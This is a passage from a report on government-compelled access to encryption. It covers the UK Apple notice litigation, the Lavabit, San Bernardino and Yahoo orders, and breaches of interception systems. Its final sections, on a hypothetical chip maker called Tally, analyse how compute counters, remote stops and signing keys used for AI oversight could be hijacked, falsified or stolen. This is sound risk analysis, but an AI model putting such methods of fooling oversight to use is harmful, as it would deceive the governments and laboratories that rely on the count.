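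The tribunal ruled on 7 April. The judges had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but they still rejected the claim that publishing the "bare details", meaning who was suing whom and about what, would damage national security. Their full reasons are in a private judgment. In the public one, they disclosed that Apple was challenging the Home Secretary over the power to issue TCNs, and warned readers not to treat the judgment as a sign that the press reports were accurate.

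The day before the March hearing, Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals filed a separate claim against the whole system of TCNs, arguing that it was unlawful, unnecessary and too secret. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal directed the government in July 2025 to agree "assumed facts" with Apple for a seven-day hearing in early 2026. This lets lawyers argue in public about what the law would be if certain things were true, without anyone having to say whether they are. The tribunal had used this method in the cases that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about British and American surveillance. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that the parties had to sustain "the fiction that the order does not exist". The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp, the messaging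 company, join the case.

A tribunal document of 27 August 2025 gave the most detailed account so far of what the notice might contain. Computer Weekly reported in *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* that the assumed obligations applied to iCloud users everywhere, with or without ADP. Apple would have to remove electronic protection where practicable and be able to disclose several categories of stored data. The notice would not allow bulk collection, and agencies would still need warrants, although one warrant can cover several people in a single investigation.

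The article's headline also said that court documents "confirm" the worldwide reach, but assumed facts cannot confirm it. Bernard Keenan, a specialist in surveillance law at University College London, told Computer Weekly that the assumed facts were so specific that readers could easily infer the terms of the real order. That inference is fair, because the tribunal had told the two parties who knew the truth to agree on the assumed facts, but it is weaker evidence than a finding by the judges.

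### American pressure and a narrower notice

American politicians objected as soon as the story broke. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that forcing Apple to create a backdoor into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. Two days later President Trump met the British Prime Minister. He afterwards told The Spectator, "We told them you can't do this", and compared the demand to what one hears about China. Vice President Vance also complained publicly that day about British treatment of American technology companies, but he was talking about free speech. The Prime Minister replied that Britain would not want to "reach across US citizens".

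The secrecy rules made the dispute worse. In March, Apple and Google told American lawmakers that they could not say whether they had received technical capability notices (TCNs).

In July the Financial Times quoted two senior British officials who said the government was looking for a way out. An official in the technology department told the newspaper that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that Britain had agreed to drop its mandate for a backdoor into Americans' data. The British government did not confirm this, and the tribunal's document eight days later was still based on the assumption that the notice applied worldwide.

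On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing for withdrawal. The Home Office would not comment. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* reports that the new order covers British citizens and that it is unclear how Apple would tell a British citizen living in America from an American living in Britain. Caroline Wilson Palow, the legal director of Privacy International, called the change progress but warned that the new order might be "just as big a threat" to security worldwide.

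If the reports are right, Britain issued a narrower order after pressure from a foreign ally. The British official's remark in July suggests that the pressure was a cause, though no minister has said so. The change did not help British users, since new users there still could not turn on ADP. The United States had unusual influence as a close intelligence partner and Apple's home country, so a smaller country whose citizens were affected might not have obtained the same result.

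### From the first complaint to the second

On 6 October 2025 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances" that the tribunal did not explain. Computer Weekly, which obtained the order, reported that Apple and the Home Office had agreed to end the case. Keenan suggested that Apple may have expected to lose against a notice limited to Britain. Apple did not comment on the lawsuit, but said it was "gravely disappointed" that British customers could not have ADP while data breaches were increasing.

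Privacy International and Liberty continued their claim without knowing the current terms of the order they were challenging. They asked to see the terms of any revised notice, but the tribunal refused, noting that neither Apple nor the Home Office had publicly confirmed that there was one. In February 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to tell a requester whether it held any information about the notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

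Apple began a new claim in July 2026 without giving a public reason. Liberty (2026) announced it on 4 August, after the tribunal notified the campaign groups. The main argument at a hearing on 17 September was again about secrecy, this time over whether the government could keep refusing to confirm that a notice existed. The tribunal held one part of the hearing in public, another without the campaign groups, and a third without the groups or Apple. A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties.

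### What the tribunal found in November 2026

The Home Office gave evidence that ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice, and that it had investigated the newspaper reports and identified no government source. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), it gave no details of those investigations and produced no assessment showing that the information released in April 2025 had done any harm.

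The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), decided that the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirming the notice would damage national security. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" in the subject already knew about it. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their inference that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the US administration. Two American lawmakers told the tribunal that Apple had permission to speak to the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not to Congress.

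Courts had become more demanding about claims of this kind since 2025. Keenan and Basri trace the change to a case in which MI5 turned out to have given false evidence. The court held that the respect due to a government assessment depends on confidence in how officials prepared it. It also required a party relying on "neither confirm nor deny" to tell the court about any arguable departure from the policy. According to Keenan and Basri, the Apple ruling was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. Previously, ministers could keep an order secret by settling or abandoning the case.

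The tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice (TCN), but did not confirm its terms. The public account of a worldwide order in January 2025, and of a replacement that September for British users only, still rests on press reports, remarks by American officials and facts assumed for the case. The judges accepted that publishing all of the evidence would damage national security, and will decide later which details can be published.

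Secrecy also delayed the review of the notice. The tribunal dealt with disputes about disclosure in March and April 2025, in October 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, and the full hearing will now take place at least two years after the reported date of the notice. Secrecy was not the only cause. The replacement notice appears to have ended Apple's first claim, and Apple brought its second only five months before the campaign groups' hearing, which was set for December 2026. The parties then agreed that the December date was impractical. The groups could bring a case about Apple only because somebody told the Washington Post about the notice. Without the leak, Apple could still have gone to the tribunal, but the public might never have known that the notice existed.

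In a 2018 essay, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had doubted the government's argument for secrecy. According to Martin, they thought the workings of such a scheme were likely to come out eventually, and that criminals who learned of it would not all move to another service. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer at Royal Holloway, University of London, adds that a notice that can take an encryption service from millions of people is not like a live operation and should not have the same protection. His distinction is persuasive as a reason to disclose that a notice exists, especially after Apple had publicly withdrawn the service, but less so for technical details that could help a suspect avoid surveillance.

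### What the tribunal has still to decide

The parties expect a full hearing on whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the judges said they can decide two of them entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires. Computer Weekly describes only one precedent, a case about the messaging service Telegram. That case implied that systematically weakening encryption is a disproportionate interference with privacy.

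The government compares iCloud to a house, a parcel or a car, which the police can search with a judge's permission. A spokesperson told Martin that the powers have strict safeguards and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. Apple has lawfully helped investigators for years, the spokesperson said, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". On this view, elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms, should make decisions about public safety. Police forces are particularly concerned about child sexual abuse. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, nobody can detect illegal images on Apple's servers when ADP is on, so any check would have to happen on the user's device before encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and later dropped it after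 criticism.

This case is strong for accounts with standard protection, where Apple already holds the keys. According to Computer Weekly, Apple is unlikely to win on those. The word "maintain" is harder to justify for ADP, because Apple cannot read what ADP protects and would have to take back keys it has given up. The government can reply that it is keeping an ability it had before customers could opt out.

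Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty argues that end-to-end encryption protects people's bank details, health information and private conversations, and that a backdoor would put all of these at risk. Warrants only partly answer her objection. They limit whose data the police may read, but British customers who had not turned on Advanced Data Protection before Apple withdrew it can no longer get it, even if no one suspects them of anything. The appeal to elected authority is also hard to reconcile with ministers' secrecy. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, declined to discuss the notice when a lawmaker raised it in Parliament earlier in 2026, and for almost two years MPs could not hold the government to account for a decision it would not admit making.

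Apple's point about regulating customers' security also applies beyond iCloud. If ministers can use a TCN to stop a telecommunications operator from getting rid of its decryption keys, a company covered by the law could not rely on protecting itself from coercion by designing a service it cannot unlock.

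## What did earlier orders demand of Lavabit, Apple and Yahoo?

American authorities made comparable demands years before Britain's notice to Apple, and much more of the record of those demands is public. In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, a small email service, to hand over its private keys. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a locked phone. Yahoo fought secret surveillance directives in 2007 and 2008, and reportedly scanned all its customers' incoming mail under an order in 2015.

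### Lavabit: surrender the key

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, which had more than 400,000 users. Storage encryption scrambled paying customers' messages on Lavabit's servers so that, in theory, only the customer could read them. Transport encryption protected everything sent between customers and the servers, including passwords. Lavabit had only five private keys for transport encryption, one for each mail protocol it supported, and all its customers relied on the same five.

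On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to collect metadata from one customer's account, such as the sender, recipient and time of each message, but not the contents. The order relied on the Pen/Trap Statute, which covers devices that log a telephone's incoming and outgoing numbers. The statute requires providers to give the technical help needed to install one. Levison eventually let the FBI connect a device, but it received only scrambled traffic and could not separate out the target's.

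The private keys would solve that problem but would also expose everyone else. Agee (2014) explained for the federal appeal court in *In re: Under Seal* that anyone with such a key could read the traffic it protected and impersonate the company's server. In some circumstances, the holder could also decrypt previously recorded traffic.

Levison proposed to collect the target's metadata himself. He asked for $2,000 to deliver the data at the end of the order's 60 days, and another $1,500 to provide daily updates. This would have kept the keys at Lavabit and the other customers' traffic private. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what a hostile company chose to hand over. A regulator would have the same objection to a data centre that offered to report its own computing.

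On 16 July the district court issued a warrant for the keys under the Stored Communications Act, a law on access to data that providers hold. Lavabit objected that this was a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, and that it placed an undue burden on the business. The judge called the warrant "very narrow, specific". The law limited the FBI to one account, but the keys would let it collect every customer's data. The judge thought it reasonable to rely on the government not to do so.

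The judge ordered Levison to produce the keys by 2 August. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On 5 August the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in a usable electronic format. He did so two days later and then shut Lavabit down. By then the FBI had lost six weeks of data about its target, and the shutdown ended email service for all of Lavabit's other customers.

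In April 2014 the appeal court upheld the contempt ruling. The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Lavabit in court, notes that the decision did not settle whether or how the government can compel a provider to disclose its private keys. On appeal, Levison argued that the Pen/Trap Statute requires a provider to help attach the device, but not to make its output readable. This argument had some basis, because one clause of the statute mentions only the "installation" of a device, while the next also mentions its "operation". But he had told the lower court only that surrendering the keys would compromise all of his network's secure communications. The judges held that the new argument came too late, and that his lack of a lawyer for part of the case was no excuse. Since the Pen/Trap order alone was enough to support the ruling, they did not consider the warrant or the constitutional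 objection.

The ruling is therefore weak authority for seizing a signing key like Tally's. But Levison had to hand over his keys eight months before the appeal court ruled, and winning the appeal would not have made them secret again.

### Apple: write and sign new software

The order to Apple let the company keep its key but required it to use the key for the FBI. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone one of them had used, and the phone's owner had consented. But the phone was locked with a passcode and could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

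The government applied for an order under the All Writs Act on 16 February 2016, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted it the same day without hearing from Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple's help to do three things:

- bypass or disable the automatic erasure, whether or not the user had turned it on
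- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection
- stop the phone's software from adding any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware imposed

With these changes, a computer could guess the passcode. If each attempt took a tenth of a second, it could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 17 minutes.

The order suggested that Apple provide a "signed" software file. Like Tally's chips, an iPhone loads system software only if the company has signed it. The FBI could have hired engineers to write the same program, but only Apple had the private key needed to sign it.

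The order also required the file to contain the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. Changing the identifier would invalidate the signature, so Apple would have to sign a new file for every phone. The order therefore affected other customers less directly than the Lavabit order did. It still put them at risk, because once the software existed, prosecutors could ask a court to make Apple sign a copy for another phone, and Apple could no longer object that the work was difficult.

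The order let Apple load the software at its own premises and give the FBI remote access, or use another method if the government agreed. Apple had to tell the government the reasonable cost of the work, and had five business days to ask for relief if it thought the burden unreasonable. Apple asked the court to cancel the order.

### Two courts and the New York Telephone factors

On 29 February, less than two weeks after the California order, a magistrate judge in New York refused a request to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's iPhone (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). The task was easier for Apple than the one in the San Bernardino case. The New York phone ran iOS 7, an older version of Apple's phone software whose passcode Apple could already bypass. Apple told the court it could not do this on any phone running iOS 8 or later. The San Bernardino phone ran iOS 9, so the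 government wanted Apple to create an ability it did not have.

Orenstein's first objection was to the government's use of the All Writs Act. Orders under the Act must be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In his view, this excludes a power that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant, because otherwise the government could use the courts to bypass Congress. He pointed to years of debate in Congress about access to encrypted data. One weakness of this argument is that Congress's inaction is poor evidence of what it wanted, since it also failed to pass three bills introduced in 2015 that would have prohibited this kind of order.

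He then considered closeness, burden and need, the three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977), the case about recording dialled numbers. He found that all three favoured Apple. Pym did not analyse them in the order, but they can also be applied to the California case.

The telephone company was close to the crime because suspects were probably using its lines to commit it. It was also a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. Apple no longer owned either of the iPhones. The government argued in New York that Apple still licensed the software that was obstructing the search of the phone. Orenstein replied that the dealer's crime was selling methamphetamine, not Apple's software. He added that if a licence were enough, the government could compel the maker of almost any connected product to help it watch users. His reasoning would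 help Apple equally in California, as well as a company like Tally whose firmware runs on other people's chips. The government's best answer was that the Supreme Court had expressly allowed orders against innocent third parties who are "in a position to frustrate" a court order.

The FBI's request put little burden on the telephone company, which already used the same recording devices to check bills and detect fraud. Apple did not normally break its own security, and said that doing so would damage customers' trust. The government argued that only the direct cost of complying should count. Orenstein disagreed, partly because the Supreme Court had considered whether the help was "offensive" to the telephone company. He also counted the combined burden of all the similar requests the government was making. When he asked whether a court could force a drug maker to supply drugs for lethal injections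 against its conscience, the government replied that it would depend on the circumstances. The burden was heavier in California, where Apple would have had to write new software to defeat its own protections.

The government's strongest argument in California, at least at first, was that it needed Apple's help. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the Department of Justice told the court that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" of completing the search. In New York, the government said that it could not safely unlock the phone alone, but it had told another court a few months earlier that investigators had technology for getting past an iPhone passcode. Orenstein concluded that the government had not proved it needed Apple.

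The claim that investigators needed Apple's help then failed in California too. The FBI unlocked the phone with a third party's help, so the case set no precedent, as Reuters noted in Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). On 29 March, Pym's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the earlier order and denied both sides' motions as moot, because there was nothing left to decide. In New York, prosecutors asked a more senior judge to grant the order that Orenstein had refused, but dropped the request in April after someone gave them the passcode.

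No appeal court has therefore decided whether the All Writs Act can make a company write and sign software to defeat its own security. Orenstein's ruling is the fuller guide because he heard both sides, but it does not bind other judges. The FBI opened one phone by another method and no longer needed Apple's signature for it, but that did not settle the legal question. A future case might involve a device that nobody outside the company can open.

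### Yahoo: secret directives and growing fines

Yahoo's first dispute took place entirely in secret. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General sent it directives under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded section 702. The directives required Yahoo to help collect, without individual warrants, the communications of customers the government reasonably believed were outside the United States. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Yahoo refused, arguing mainly that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to compel it to comply.

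The court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers could not see the ruling for four days, and could not take notes when they did, according to a company lawyer quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*. They received a copy on 5 May, and the government demanded to know that day whether Yahoo would comply.

Yahoo wanted to appeal before complying. In its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, the Department of Justice asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day if the court refused to suspend its ruling and Yahoo still did not comply. The fine would double every week. At the minimum rate, it would come to $1.75 million in the first week and a total of about $7.2 billion after 12 weeks, which the NZ Herald compares to Yahoo's revenue for 2008.

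The court refused to suspend its ruling, and Yahoo began to comply and never had to pay the fines. The review court did not decide the appeal until 22 August, by which time the fines would have reached roughly $50 billion if Yahoo had kept refusing. Yahoo could therefore challenge the directives but could not afford to disobey them during the appeal. The review court accepted that Yahoo could argue on its customers' behalf, but upheld the directives.

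With the court's permission, the government also showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over customer data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Those companies could learn that a large rival had challenged the government and lost. The public did not know about the challenge at the time.

### Yahoo: scan everyone's mail

The evidence about Yahoo's later mail scanning comes from anonymous sources. On 4 October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had built a program in 2015 to search all incoming mail in hundreds of millions of accounts for a set of characters that intelligence officials had supplied. The next day The New York Times gave a narrower account. Its sources said Yahoo had adapted existing scanning systems to look for code that only one foreign terrorist organisation used. Yahoo stored copies of matching messages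 and made them available to the FBI, according to the summary in CBS News' *Reports of Yahoo-FBI cooperation raise many questions*.

The two reports also differ on the legal basis. Reuters described a classified directive to Yahoo's legal team, while the Times described an individual order from a judge of the surveillance court. According to Stanford Law School's summary of the Times report, Yahoo could not disclose that order. Both reports could be partly right. The demand was close to an ordinary data order if Yahoo only changed the search terms in a spam filter, but it was a capability order if Yahoo had to write a new program. In that case, Yahoo might have argued, as Apple later did, that the law did not require such work. Yahoo called the Reuters report "misleading" and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". That wording did not rule out past scanning, and an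 official told the Times the collection had stopped.

In both accounts, Yahoo searched every customer's mail to find one group's messages, and this may also have put customers' security at risk. According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives asked the email engineers to build the search program without telling the security team, who found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages.

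Some specialists told Reuters that Yahoo could have challenged the breadth of the demand and the requirement to write a special program. Others thought a court could lawfully order a search for a term rather than an account, since courts had approved similar collection from telephone carriers. Yahoo's executives complied partly because they expected to lose. The company's defeat in 2008 may have influenced them, although the sources did not say so.

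### How the orders became public

| Demand | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Lavabit's keys, summer 2013 | Closure in August 2013; orders in October 2013 | Levison closed the service and a court unsealed records |
| San Bernardino iPhone, February 2016 | Same day | The order was public and Apple objected openly |
| New York iPhone, October 2015 | The next day | The judge published an order asking for Apple's views |
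| Yahoo directives, 2007 | Redacted ruling in January 2009; Yahoo's name in 2013; most of the record in September 2014 | Yahoo asked the courts to release the material |
| Yahoo mail scanning, 2015 | October 2016 | Former employees and others spoke to reporters |

The public learned of each demand because a company resisted, a judge chose to disclose it or an insider talked. If a company obeys quietly and its staff say nothing, the public may never learn of the order. The known cases are therefore not a fair sample of all orders.

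Apple's history gives some idea of how much can be missing from the public record. Before the New York case, Apple had helped the government get past the passcodes on its devices at least 70 times, and had supplied wording for the orders. By late February 2016 it was disputing about a dozen, but most people had heard only of San Bernardino. The others became known because Orenstein asked Apple for details of its other cases. Apple's lawyer, Zwillinger (2016), answered in a letter filed under seal, and the government later agreed that the information could be public. For this type of order, Apple had quietly complied about six times as often as it had openly objected, but the ratio may be different for other companies or for secret intelligence orders.

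The government may have lost some of the missing cases. The unnamed company that fell outside the old section 702 definition won its challenge in 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but the published ruling does not show its name or the changes to the directive. Officials may also drop a demand after a company objects in private. The public record therefore cannot show how often governments compel providers or how often they succeed. For the same reason, the lack of a published order to falsify a device's reports is only weak evidence that no company has received one.

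## Does access built for one government stay in its hands?

When the judge in the Lavabit case ordered the company to hand over its keys, he trusted the government not to read other customers' traffic. But even if officials follow the rules, an outsider may take over the access a company has built for them. Intruders did this in a Greek mobile network in 2004, and twenty years later hackers reached the wiretapping systems of American telephone companies. At the equipment maker Juniper, an intruder exploited a suspected weakness in a published standard.

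### Greece: taps without warrants

A telephone switch is a computer that connects calls, and most can also copy a suspect's calls to the police. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that this normally took two pieces of software in the switches that Ericsson, a Swedish manufacturer, sold to Vodafone Greece. One copied the calls, and the other was a management program in which staff entered each warrant. An auditor could compare the two to find any tap without a warrant.

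An upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone's switches the function for copying calls, but Vodafone had not bought the management program, so its staff had no normal way to order a tap or check for one. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown people installed software that used this function to send copies of calls to phones they controlled. They tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, as well as peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

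The tapping lasted about seven months. It was discovered because the intruders' software update accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of conversations intercepted is unknown. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, investigators had not identified the culprits, partly because Vodafone had destroyed visitor records and wiped access logs.

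The case is good evidence that intruders can turn an interception function against the government it was meant to serve. It is weaker evidence about legal mandates. The function was in Vodafone's network because Ericsson had included it in an upgrade, and the Greek decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the intruders' software removed.

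In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis notes that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both thought the case showed that built-in interception functions attract abuse. Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and procedures. A defender of such functions could fairly point out that Vodafone lacked the program that would have exposed the taps, but people who could rewrite a switch's software without its engineers noticing might have deceived an auditor too.

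### Juniper: a weakness changes owners

Juniper Networks, an American company, sold firewalls that can encrypt traffic between a company's offices. These firewalls use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Juniper's devices used a generator called Dual EC, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and NIST had published as a standard in 2006. In 2007, cryptographers pointed out that whoever chose the standard's fixed constant could have kept a matching secret number that made the output predictable. Nobody has proved that the NSA kept one, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, and NIST later withdrew the generator.

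Juniper had replaced the standard's constant with one of its own. In 2012 an intruder swapped Juniper's constant for another, and the company unknowingly sent the altered code to customers. It disclosed the change in December 2015. Anyone who held the secret number matching the intruder's constant could have decrypted traffic they had recorded from an affected device. Juniper declined to give further details, so the public does not know who made the swap or what they read.

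The Juniper case is relevant here because the intruder had to change so little. Researchers who examined the code found that replacing a few embedded values was enough to make the encryption breakable, because the rest of the mechanism was already in place. The case involves a weak standard, Dual EC, rather than a proven legal order, since no public evidence shows that a government ordered Juniper to use it.

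### Salt Typhoon: inside the wiretap systems

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. It broke into at least eight American communications companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the American total at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. These companies maintain equipment for court-ordered wiretaps because CALEA requires it.

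In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, announced that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The next month a senior FBI official confirmed that the intruders had accessed the CALEA systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The official added that these systems were one of several targets and not necessarily how the intruders got in. At two companies, the intruders had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap equipment.

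American officials have confirmed that Salt Typhoon reached interception systems, but not that it used them to listen to calls. The FBI and CISA listed the private communications and the wiretap information as separate losses. The FCC did not address the question in its order a year later.

The group would probably have attacked these companies even if CALEA had never existed, since it wanted much more than wiretap data and, according to the FCC, exploited known flaws that the companies could have fixed. But because of CALEA, the group could also find wiretap records, which a foreign intelligence service can use to learn which of its agents the FBI has noticed.

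In December 2024, officials could not say that they had removed the intruders. In August 2025, CISA and its partners were still warning of Chinese state-sponsored efforts to keep long-term access to networks (CISA, 2025). Johnson (2026) reported that a senior FBI official considered the threat ongoing.

The government's copies of the data are also at risk. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of a system that stores pen-register data, the kind of metadata it had first sought from Lavabit. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. The outlet could not confirm reports of a link to China. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the FBI uses the affected networks to manage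 wiretaps.

American regulators disagree about who must protect the carriers' systems. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling in November under a new chairman. The majority held that the relevant duty covers only interception inside a carrier's switching premises, and preferred the companies' voluntary commitments. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, calling the commitments "handshake agreements without teeth". The FBI's findings support her on one point, because at two companies the intruders reached the wiretap equipment from elsewhere in the network, and protecting only the equipment would not have been enough.

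Secrecy may also have delayed repairs. Gallagher reports that a 2022 study found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks and that CISA withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the intruders did not get in through the signalling weakness the study identified.

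These cases cannot show how often unauthorized parties gain control of access mechanisms. Many telephone networks have interception systems, and most have no publicly known breach. But an undelivered text message exposed the Greek taps, and Juniper's altered constant went unnoticed for three years, so there have probably been more breaches than are publicly known.

### Can a better design keep the access safe?

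*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen security specialists including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, argued that guaranteed government access would make everyone less secure. A well-designed messaging app can make a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed government access would require someone to keep those keys or an equivalent.

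The access feature also makes a product more complex, because it has to work alongside every other feature and each combination may contain a mistake. Outsiders would have trouble testing it because the police would use it in secret. It would concentrate risk, since a store of keys to everyone's data is worth far more to an attacker than one person's key. The specialists pointed to the recent theft of millions of personnel records from a single US government agency. They also asked what a company should do when many countries, some of them repressive, demand the same access.

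Levy and Robinson (2018), two of GCHQ's technical directors, later argued in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that each design should be judged by whether it would make abuse more likely or an attack easier. They accepted part of the criticism, and called a government-controlled store of keys to everyone's data a "catastrophically dumb solution". But they denied that a system is simply either secure or insecure, since users already trust a provider to write sound code and protect its signing keys.

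Levy and Robinson proposed six principles. Agencies should seek access only with legal authority and when no less intrusive method will do. They should adapt their methods as technology changes, and accept that they will sometimes get nothing. No government should have unrestricted access to users' data, and a human employee of the provider should take part in every request. The access system should not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users. Finally, the system should be transparent, with expert review of its design and probably some public audit of its use.

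They suggested, for example, that a provider could silently add the police to a suspect's chat or call. The conversation would still be end-to-end encrypted, but with one more endpoint. They compared this to an ordinary wiretap.

A reply in Lawfare called the essay "something different" from the usual arguments, but still treated the security risks of exceptional access as the underlying issue. In May 2019 Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other companies, campaign groups and experts answered the proposal in an open letter. They argued that a provider could hide the extra participant only by changing how it hands out keys and making its app mislead users about who is in the conversation. Users could then no longer rely on the list of participants, which would break Levy and Robinson's own principle about trust.

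Levy and Robinson said that only the target's device, and possibly those of the target's contacts, would suppress the notification. But if the provider puts the hiding feature in its ordinary app, every user has it. If it sends a special version to the target alone, it is signing altered software for one person's device, as the FBI wanted Apple to do in 2016. The critics have the stronger argument, though it counts against one design, not every possible one.

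The technical dispute was still open in 2026. Cryptographers were working on protocols that would give police access to a suspect's data without weakening other people's security. Some scholars replied that even a secure version could be objectionable, because privacy involves more than security. British practice fell short of the 2018 principle of transparency, since ministers fought to keep the notice to Apple secret. In the United States, Salt Typhoon strengthened the critics' case. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which police find hardest to tap.

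### Counters, remote stops and signing keys

Some of these objections are weaker for AI oversight. A counter like Tally's does not require anyone to keep the keys to private messages. Laboratories and regulators would know it exists, so outside experts could test it openly. Concentration of risk is harder to avoid, because many data centres may depend on the same company's software. The harm from a takeover would depend on what the intruder could make the chips do.

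A thief who gains access to a function that only reports totals might learn which laboratory is training a large model, and when. This resembles the telephone companies' loss of wiretap records, and designers can limit it by making the function report less. But an intruder who changes the software around a "read-only" function can do more than read. The Greek interception function only copied calls, yet the intruders' update also stopped text messages. Someone with similar control over Tally's counter could falsify the total as well as read it.

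A remote stop would cause more immediate damage, but its use would be hard to hide. The Greek intruders benefited from staying unnoticed for months, whereas a data centre's staff would notice a shutdown at once. An attacker might therefore break in quietly and save the stop for a war or a close race between laboratories. The wiretapping cases give little idea of how likely that is. If the design uses operating licences that expire, an attacker can stop the chips by blocking renewals, or keep banned chips running by stealing the renewal key. Foreign buyers may fear a remote stop even if nobody breaks in, and Chinese officials already suspect Nvidia's chips of containing hidden functions.

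A stolen signing key could be worse than either, because the thief could replace the software that does the reporting and stopping. Levy and Robinson's argument partly applies here. Chip makers already have signing keys, and customers already trust them to keep those keys safe, so oversight need not add a new way into the chips. But it does give more people a reason to want the key, since a thief with Tally's key could deceive every government that relies on the count. As with Juniper's firewalls, the devices might appear to work normally for years. Even if Tally discovered the theft, it could replace the key only if the chips' designers had planned for that. A chip with the old public key built permanently into its hardware would keep accepting the thief's software.

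## Which keys does AI oversight depend on, and what could a compelled holder do with them?

Tally has one signing key, but real AI chips depend on several keys, most of them held by a few companies. NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips for training large AI models, already runs identity, firmware-signing and attestation systems for its own products. It built them mainly to protect customers' data in the cloud, and many proposals for AI oversight would build on them.

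### The keys and their holders

The 2026 survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), in need of research, or speculative. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature. The table applies these ratings to the main parts of AI oversight, with some updated to reflect later evidence.

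| Part of oversight | Who holds the key or control | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
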